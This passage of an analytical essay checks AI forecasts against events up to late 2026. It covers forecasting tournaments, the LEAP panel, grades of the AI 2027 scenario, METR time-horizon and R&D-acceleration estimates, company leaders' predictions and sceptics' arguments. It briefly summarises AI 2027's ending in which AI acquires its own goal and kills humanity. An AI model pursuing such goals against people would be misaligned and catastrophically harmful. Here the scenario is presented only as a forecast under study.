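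By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. Both groups had expected much less progress in AI than occurred. Three of the four AI questions were about scores on the tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

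| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four are treated as yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.82 and the experts had 0.58. A forecast of 50% on every question would have scored 0.25.

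The two groups were nevertheless about equally accurate over all 38 questions. One reason may be that the experts overestimated progress in climate technology by more than the superforecasters did. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, which made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate technology. Predicting faster progress in every field to correct for the caution about AI would have made the hydrogen forecasts worse.

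Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all the participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably. The median may have done slightly better than predicting no change, but it did not beat extending the trend.

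This supports Kurzweil's general approach more than his dates, because the tournament's questions covered the next two or three years, while he extended his trends for almost half a century.

The organisers also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to trust, but the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Forecasters who worried about extinction were about as accurate on these questions as those who did not. The test was weak, though, because almost everyone expected the answers to many of the questions, and such questions do little to separate skilled forecasters from lucky ones.

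The result still makes it harder to judge singularity forecasts by the same people's shorter-range predictions, because in this group their record on those predictions did not help identify whose forecasts about 2100 to believe.

### A panel that forecasts every month

A one-time tournament gives forecasters no chance to learn from their mistakes. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects new forecasts every month from computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public.

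The panel's early forecasts were too low again. In late 2025 its members predicted the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

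The programming forecast was wrong by about five years, but the test was small. A commenter on the Institute's post pointed out that the section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved one each and three in total, so the new model raised the combined total by two. Even so, the experts had expected a gain of that size to take years.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts from the panel and elsewhere with events up to October 2026. Todd sits on the panel and had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but he included forecasts he got wrong. The table below includes FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Todd's forecast for it was higher than most of the panel's.

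| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (hard) | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Best score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
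| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd gives an even higher figure for LiveCodeBench Pro, 53% by the end of 2025. The problems in the test change every quarter, which may explain the difference.

Todd blames his low forecasts on two mistakes. First, AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, he extended test scores in a straight line. If a score rises from 5% to 10% in a year, a straight line gives 15% the next year and 20% the year after, while continued doubling gives 20% and then 40%. Both forecasts "extend the current trend", so even this simple rule requires the forecaster to choose a starting date and a scale. Todd says his forecasts had improved by the end of 2025, once he had corrected both mistakes.

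In the spring of 2026, the panel turned to predicting when a model would succeed on 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute's June update, uses the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of the longest software tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

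| Group | Median date for eight-hour tasks | Median time horizon expected at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 3.5 hours |
| Experts | 2030 | 3.4 hours |
| Public | 2037 | 3 hours |

When the survey opened on 20 April, the best time horizon was 1.5 hours. In May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results. Todd dates the three-hour mark to April, eight months earlier than the panel forecast.

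The experts' two answers are also hard to reconcile. To rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December, the time horizon would have to double about every seven months. At that rate it would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert gave 2030 as the year by which it had an even chance of doing so. The two medians may not match any one panellist's answers, and some of the experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown. The superforecasters' answers imply a much smaller slowdown. On this question they expected more from AI than the experts did, although they had expected less in 2022 and, as of December 2025, still usually did when the two groups disagreed.

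The public still expected the slowest progress. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts did in 71% of the panel's forecasts. The experts expected far less than the heads of the leading AI companies did.

The Forecasting Research Institute described three possible states of AI in 2030 to its panel, including one of rapid progress. In an early result, it reported that the experts gave rapid progress a 23% probability, but it had asked them what share of the panel would say in 2030 that this description fitted best. It corrected the wording after criticism from readers, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*.

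The share of the panel that an expert expects to choose "rapid" can differ from the probability the expert gives to rapid progress. An expert who sees a 23% chance that everyone on the panel will choose "rapid", and otherwise expects no one to, will answer 23%. An expert who is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of colleagues to exaggerate it, will give the same answer. The Institute asked about the panel's vote because it needed a way to settle a vague description, and a vote at least gives a definite answer.

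### The missed forecasts on mathematics

The largest error was in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd gives the median answer as about 2054. He writes that AI seems to have solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

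The respondents gave even odds of a solution by 2054, which leaves some chance of an early one. If the chance is the same every year, even odds over thirty years mean about 2.3% a year, or roughly 4% by September 2026. If the Navier–Stokes solution holds up, a forecaster who had said 4% would get a Brier score of 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1.

Todd did little better. He put the chance at 7% by December 2027, although he expected faster progress than most of the panel did. He did not expect AI to master FrontierMath so soon, and he thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath or the Olympiad, and having the new ideas that an open problem needs. That view was reasonable in 2025, and many mathematicians would have shared it, but the gap turned out to be small.

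The same improvements in AI caused the misses on MATH, the Olympiad, FrontierMath and the open problems, so they are not four separate failures. Similarly, the failure of one technology made five of Kurzweil's predictions about virtual reality wrong. The superforecasters' probabilities for the four AI outcomes in the tournament show how much this matters. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four was about 1 in 32,000, and a miss that large would be good reason to stop trusting the forecasters. If the four depended entirely on one underlying trend, the chance was as high as 2.3%, the lowest of the four probabilities. The second calculation is nearer the truth, though it still shows that the forecasters made one bad mistake.

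The same caution applies to agreement between methods, because the people using them all watched the same AI releases and many read one another's forecasts. Sarma and colleagues note that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and they treat this as stronger evidence on the grounds that the methods are independent. The agreement shows that the news from AI was striking, which is already clear from any one method. Sarma and colleagues are more convincing when they write that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration.

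### The economy

Forecasters have been more accurate about AI's effect on the economy. Todd and most of the panel expected no large effect on economic output or employment by 2026, and there has been none. People who expect AGI soon mostly predicted this too, so the result doesn't support either side in the dispute over the singularity. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while.

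The groups surveyed mostly expect AI to have modest economic effects for some years yet. In *How fast is AI going to develop?*, the investment writer Klement summarises a 2026 survey by Ezra Karger and colleagues of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. If AI progressed moderately up to 2030, respondents expected it to add only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points to annual economic growth. Even if it progressed rapidly, only people in the AI industry expected growth above 4% a year. Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, reported on a survey of similar groups but emphasised the fastest scenarios, in which growth could reach rates not seen since the Second World War and fewer people would have jobs.

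A singularity is a change in human life, so forecasts of AI's effects on society matter more to it than any test score. A score of 94% on FrontierMath is a precise measurement, but nobody has worked out how gains on a mathematics test translate into changes in wages, medicine or government. Forecasters who were badly wrong about the scores have so far been right about the economy. That could continue if companies are slow to use what AI can do, or the economic effects could arrive late and all at once.

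More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including several about the labour force and the share of the economy that comes from software. Another is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. The question has a clear test and a deadline, but forecasters have to predict Bostrom's standards as well as the technology.

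## AI 2027 and other recent dated forecasts, checked against events

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published AI 2027, a detailed story in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent around the end of 2027. AI 2027 includes figures for test scores, revenue and computing power along the way, so readers can check the story against events as they happen.

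### The story and its date

Kokotajlo had already forecast the next five years of AI in a 2021 blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like". In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the new scenario, jokes that Kokotajlo "got it all right" and then lists the exceptions. American limits on chip exports and an AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy both arrived well before Kokotajlo's dates, and the wave of AI propaganda he expected did not come. It was still a remarkable forecast to make more than a year before ChatGPT. But many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and readers naturally remember the post that fitted best.

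In AI 2027, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research substantially, which sets off an intelligence explosion. China steals the leading American model, and the two countries race each other. The story then splits into two endings. In one, AI kills everyone by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

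In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028 and that of his *AI 2027* co-author Eli Lifland was 2031, according to Lifland in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. They define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Neither thought it more likely than not that AGI would arrive by the end of 2027. The scenario's date was closer to their mode, the single year they considered most likely.

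The most likely year in a forecast (the mode) can be years earlier than the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 16% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and smaller chances in each later year. The mode is 2027, but the median is late 2029, when the cumulative chance reaches 50%.

A story built by choosing the most likely next step each time can reach AGI even sooner. Suppose AGI needs four stages in a row. Each will most likely take six months, but the average is twelve because delays can be long. Adding up the most likely durations gives 24 months, but if the durations follow a gamma distribution, a common choice for waiting times, the most likely total is 42 months.

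Detail also makes the whole story less probable, since every added event is another chance to be wrong. A story with ten turning points, each 80% likely given the ones before, has an 11% chance of being right throughout (0.8¹⁰). Readers often find a detailed story more probable, because causes and characters make it easier to imagine than a bare claim. In an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled that the team gave perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goal that the AI in the story acquires, and said that any specific guess about its goal would be unlikely. The low probability of the full story doesn't make an intelligence explosion in 2027 unlikely, because one could happen in many other ways.

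### Grading the scenario

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what happened. They measured the pace of change in each quantity, where 100% means as fast as in the scenario and 50% means half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 65% in February 2026 and, with more data, at about 75% by July.

| Quantity | In AI 2027 | What happened |
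|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue rate, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's annual revenue rate, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
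| China merges its AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |

Todd made the comparison for September 2026. The clearest early miss was the SWE-bench forecast. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise 13 points from 72% in a few months, but it rose 2.5 points. The valuation forecast also missed at first, but in the spring of 2026 Lifland wrote in comments on the newsletter Second Thoughts that valuations were close to the scenario's April figure of $1 trillion.

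The grade for AI 2027's forecast of METR's time horizon depends on which curve is used. The published graph mistakenly showed a curve that did not match any actual run of the forecast's model. Progress was at 66% of the pace of that curve and 104% of the pace of a central run of the model. The forecast is therefore a miss if graded against the published curve but a hit if graded against the model.

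The overall figure also depends on how the grader averages. The February estimate of 58–66% gives each category of prediction equal weight. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred equal weighting by category, which gives the lowest figure. In August, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a range of 70–90%, but the group had by then dropped the oldest predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. Some of the improvement may therefore come from leaving out the SWE-bench miss.

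The story runs 32 months, from April 2025 to December 2027. At 75% of the pace, its events would take about 43 months (32 ÷ 0.75), which moves the ending to about November 2028.

| Pace | Months needed | New date for December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 55 | November 2029 |
| 65% | 49 | May 2029 |
| 75% | 43 | November 2028 |
| 90% | 36 | April 2028 |

Even the slowest of these paces delays the ending by less than two years, but this assumes that the pace stays constant. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow. Allowing for this moved the projected intelligence explosion from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

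The calculation also assumes that the second half of the story follows from the first. A commenter on Second Thoughts objected that AI 2027 is two stories, one in which AI improves at an ordinary rate until early 2027 and another in which it then quickly takes over most office work. Good grades for the first story are weak evidence for the second. The link between them is how much AI speeds up AI research, and the February grade for that was only 17%. Kokotajlo replied that the group had overestimated the speed-up at the start of the story, which made the whole forecast too high, but that the speed-up was rising about as steeply as expected. He had only estimates of the speed-up for both years, not direct measurements.

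### Later, then much earlier

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the AI 2027 forecasters had moved their predicted end of the world to a later date. The Irish Examiner contrasted the scenario's 2027 date for AI that can program on its own with a new date in the early 2030s. Lifland objected that such reports compared the group's old mode, or most likely year, with a new median, and treated his own settings in the group's public model as Kokotajlo's view. The medians had moved later, but by three or four years at most.

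Lifland's notes on why he changed his mind are unusually frank. In 2021 he discounted short timelines because he thought people who go into AI safety are biased towards them. By July 2022 he had concluded that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU tests. He no longer remembers exactly why his median moved from 2038 to 2035 in 2024, but thinks it was partly because he spent time with people who had shorter timelines. From 2021 to April 2025 his median moved earlier five times in a row, which suggests he reacted too slowly, as the AI researchers in the surveys seem to have done.

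In 2025 the group moved its forecasts to later dates partly because it corrected its model, and those corrections are little evidence about AI itself. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that METR's time horizon was doubling about every four months, instead of the five and a half they had assumed. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to lower his estimate of the time horizon a fully automated programmer needs from three years to one.

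Because nobody knows what time horizon that job requires, the group gave most weight in August to a different measure, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 2 means they work twice as fast. Kokotajlo chose 20 as the level at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. If uplift starts at u and its excess over 1 doubles every T months, it reaches 20 in T × log₂(19/(u − 1)) months. Kokotajlo chose 2 for u and 5 for T, which gives 21 months, or May 2028.

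The present uplift, u, is uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Responses to an Anthropic staff survey averaged 4. Lowering u from 4 to 1.2 moves the date only from September 2027 to May 2029. The doubling time, T, matters more than u, just as it mattered more than the estimate of the brain in Kurzweil's forecast. If T is ten months, Kokotajlo's date moves from May 2028 to early 2030.

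### The November revision

On 5 November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, after eleven weeks of studying internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

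Five days later the AI Futures Project moved its dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the authors forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than a year earlier, Lifland's median date for that had been 2035.

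A change this large is not by itself a sign of bad forecasting. In August, the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November, and METR's estimates imply a speedup of about that size. If something that unexpected happens, a forecaster should change their mind a lot. The size of the change should depend on how likely METR's estimates would have been if the old view were right.

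Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a 10% chance to a fast world and 90% to a slow one. Reports of a large speed-up by November have a 40% chance of appearing in the fast world and a 1% chance in the slow one. If such a report appears, the forecaster should raise the chance of the fast world to 82%. But if measurement errors or unrelated causes give the slow world a 15% chance of producing the same report, the chance of the fast world should rise only to 23%.

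METR's report could have appeared in the slow world in several ways. The estimate comes largely from an index of test scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that other assumptions about how hard the test questions are gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further caveats from METR, including that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier growth may have been unusually slow. The most striking figure came from staff, who estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

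Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it lasted. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She also said that the debate most needs far more and better concrete evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out* (2026).

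Mother Jones also describes a report with richer data that OpenAI released the same month. On a measure similar to METR's, OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress, although many of its employees were using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day. If AI assistance could double the speed of research, OpenAI should have seen a much larger increase. Anthropic may have had better internal models, or it may have been catching up with its rivals, which is easier than moving ahead of them.

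The AI Futures Project supported its new date with several methods. Simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, while the group's full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods use Anthropic's data or METR's estimate of its pace. The group also wrote that it had hurried, that its modelling might contain errors and that it had reached no firm conclusion about why its old model was wrong.

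Other forecasters thought the news should not have been a surprise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people were revising their views late, since the companies had been describing the same acceleration for months. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he noted that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Yet Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were now treating that outcome as the baseline.

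Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that the report made him much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. The explosion depends on whether improvements can sustain themselves with a fixed amount of computing power, which is a version of Yudkowsky's question, and a single year of faster progress does not answer it.

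The AI Futures Project was right to move its dates earlier, since AI had improved faster all year than the group expected. Its confidence in 2027 is harder to justify, because much of the evidence for that date came from one company and was not public.

### Minutes or hours

METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to how its success rate falls as software tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's revised estimates of early 2026, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with threefold before 2024 (doubling about every seven months).

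The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks these figures are badly misleading about real work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), he used data from OpenAI and Google on how their own researchers use AI. At an 80% success rate, AI could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI one, or roughly six and nine hours. The original AI 2027 forecast was more than 100 times too long.

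Part of the gap arises because METR times programmers who are generally skilled but new to the project, and someone who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. That still leaves a factor of three or four. Naam attributes the rest to the choice of tasks, since a benchmark needs problems that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and much real work is messier.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If real-work time horizons double every four months, as Kokotajlo assumed for METR's measure, they will reach today's benchmark level in about 20 months. Naam's claim that real-work horizons are growing more slowly is therefore more important than the gap itself. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's real-work horizon lengthened much less than either AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's chart implied. If it doubles only once a year, the five doublings will take five years. But four months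 at one company is a short record, and researchers may hand over harder work as models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

The objection is stronger against the original AI 2027 forecast than against the newer ones. Its authors had warned that real tasks might take AI longer to master than benchmark tasks, and by August 2026 they were giving more weight to coding uplift than to time horizons. A 16-minute horizon also doesn't limit AI to 16-minute jobs. A model that succeeds on a three-hour task one time in three can still save a researcher up to three hours if it is cheap to rerun and the researcher can check the result quickly. Checking is harder on the messy tasks that concern Naam.

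### What company leaders promised

Heads of AI companies also give dates, usually in interviews and short posts. In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. He didn't specify whose code. People still wrote most of the world's software in September 2025, so the forecast failed as a claim about the industry. It came true sooner at his own company, at least for Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code and so is hardly typical. Cherny wrote in a post at the end of December that Claude had written every line he had added in the past thirty days, nearly 500 changes (quoted in *AI #149*, Mowshowitz, 2026).

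In March 2024 Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. No AI had outperformed people in every area by the end of 2025, so his first prediction was wrong on any ordinary reading, though "smarter" has no agreed test.

Sam Altman did better in June 2025, when he predicted that 2026 would probably bring systems that could produce novel insights. AI systems did prove important open theorems that year. Todd says that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, foresaw the progress in mathematics when almost nobody else did. Altman also said that robots that can do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

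Todd found that company leaders were the main group whose forecasts had been too optimistic over the previous 18 months, and only slightly. In his judgement, someone who took a leader's "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done "pretty well". Although the leaders had products to sell, dismissing their forecasts as sales talk would have been a mistake.

Todd's rule multiplies the promised time by a factor between one and three. AI 2027's pace of 75% corresponds to a factor of 1.33, near the lower end. The range soon becomes too wide to be useful as the promised time grows. Musk made his claim about 2029 almost six years ahead, so the rule gives a range from 2029 to about 2041.

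### The same news, different dates

In November 2026, forecasters who had followed the same events still disagreed by more than a decade. Earlier that year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he announced that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of progress in mathematics. Two weeks later, in a debate on Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median forecast of 2040 for full automation.

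The 2030 and 2040 forecasts are for different events. AI could match every kind of expert in 2030 and still take another decade to automate all work, much of which is physical. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. That forecast is closer to those of the AI Futures Project, which gave a 35–65% chance of a similar level of AI a year earlier. So the disagreement is smaller than the gap between 2030 and 2040 suggests, but it is still large.

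Some forecasts made in November can be checked very soon. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, as seeing a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or a government would be overthrown, though he gave no numerical probability.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2027 are easier to score. If AI doesn't surpass top experts before 2028, an author who said 65% will get a Brier score of 0.42 and one who said 35% will get 0.12. If it does, the scores swap. But since August the group has forecast only what will happen if development goes as fast as technically possible, and its authors are urging companies and governments to slow down. If development does slow, superintelligence may not exist by 2028, and there may be no way to tell whether the forecast was wrong.

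## What sceptics argued and how their own predictions fared

Sceptics have less in common than advocates do. According to Fisher and Severini, they share only the belief that AI cannot or will not live up to high expectations. Some think machine intelligence is impossible or far off, some expect it to arrive but to change society slowly, and some deny that anyone can give a meaningful probability for its date or its dangers. One person can hold several of these views, but different evidence counts against each.

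| Position | What it commits its holder to | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine intelligence is impossible or far off | Machines will keep failing at some tasks that people can do | A machine that does those tasks |
| AI will come but spread slowly | Output and employment will stay near their old trends for decades | A large and lasting break in either trend |
| Nobody can give its date or danger a meaningful probability | No method will show whose estimates are better | A method that proves accurate on similar events |

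Armstrong and colleagues treat claims of impossibility as predictions, but some of them imply very little about what machines will do. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem rules out machine intelligence. Under the theorem, any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic contains a true sentence it cannot prove, but Lucas claimed that a person can see the sentence is true. Armstrong and colleagues reply that this puts no limit on what a machine can do. They could extract only a weaker prediction from his argument, that advanced AI would have trouble with self-reference.

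The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar argument in 2026, which the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker says intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow without limit, because any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others. That may be true, but a machine could still be better than people at every problem people care about. Alexander also accuses Pinker of having found further progress implausible at each stage since 2019, though Alexander is not a neutral judge, since he was challenging Pinker to a debate at the time.

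### Dreyfus on rules and understanding

Hubert Dreyfus began attacking AI research in 1965 and set out his case in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Most AI programs of the time followed explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Dreyfus argued that people rely instead on bodily skill and a sense of what matters in a situation, which nobody could write down as rules. He therefore expected the programs to handle well-defined problems well but stall on everyday language and common sense.

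They did stall for decades. Armstrong and colleagues call Dreyfus's work very prescient and think it could have improved the field if he had been less antagonistic towards the people in it.

Dreyfus gave no dates, and people still argue about what he predicted. In 1965 he wrote that no chess program could play even at amateur level, and two years later the program Mac Hack beat him. His critics treated the game as a refutation. He answered that he had described only the programs of 1965. That was accurate, but Kurzweil later defended his prediction about displays in eyeglasses in the same kind of way.

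Today's language models support Dreyfus's diagnosis, because they learned language from examples after decades of attempts with hand-written rules had failed. They also count against his broader view that such abilities depend on having a human body and way of life. A defender could say that the models still don't really understand what they write, but if no performance would count as understanding, that claim no longer yields a testable prediction and has the same weakness as Lucas's.

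### Horgan and Quiggin on progress outside computing

The science writer John Horgan debated Kurzweil at the 2008 Singularity Summit as the "token skeptic". In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) recalls reminding the audience that science had made little or no progress against cancer and schizophrenia and could not explain how brains make minds. He concluded that people should not assume they would soon become superintelligent cyborgs.

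Nobody has become one, so the advice has held up. But Horgan admits that ChatGPT surprised him, and he now takes the singularity seriously, partly as a political danger. He still calls it a pseudoscientific fantasy, as he did in 2008, because the mind-body problem remains unsolved and he sees no breakthrough against cancer or mental illness.

His example of the brain is still accurate, but like Paul Allen he overestimated how much AI would depend on brain science. His cancer example is weaker. The American cancer death rate has fallen by about a third since 1991, partly because fewer people smoke, but "breakthrough" is as vague as any of Kurzweil's terms, so it is hard to say whether the decline included one.

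In a 2005 review of *The Singularity Is Near*, the Australian economist John Quiggin argued that technical progress was uneven. He could download shelves of books in minutes, but his copy of this one had taken six weeks to arrive from the United States, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for a book to come by steamship. He thought technical change outside computing and communications had slowed to a crawl.

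Economic growth since then fits that view. FAI's *kurzweilomics revisited* finds that between 2002 and 2024, American growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil had expected the economy to speed up.

Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, reissued the review on 19 October with the line that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away. This is probably a joke about forecasts whose dates keep moving back, though read literally it is a forecast for 2046 with no probability attached. Six weeks later he posted the review again in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), with a new preface that was much less definite.

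His argument there depends on the price elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how much more people buy when the price falls. If people buy a quantity Q = kP^(−ε) at price P, where k is a constant and ε is the elasticity, then their total spending is PQ = kP^(1−ε).

| Elasticity (ε) | Spending after the price falls tenfold | Spending after it falls a million-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.63 times as much | 0.06 times as much |
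| 1 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 1.2 | 1.6 times as much | 16 times as much |

According to Quiggin, elasticity has stayed so close to 1 for decades that information technology's share of the economy has barely changed, despite enormous falls in price. If superintelligent agents arrive, he expects AI to grow fast enough to take over the economy. If they don't, he expects fields such as coding and mathematics to change radically, others to change little, and investors to lose most of the money they have put into data centres. He finds the second outcome "a bit more plausible" but says no one can tell for sure.

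This is a better forecast than the October headline because it identifies something to watch. Revenue at the leading AI companies grew faster than forecasters expected up to the summer of 2026, which suggests an elasticity above 1 for AI so far, but Quiggin cites a more recent chart in which spending has levelled off. A few months of either trend won't settle the matter, since demand for a new product often grows quickly at first and then slows.

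### Marcus's dated claims

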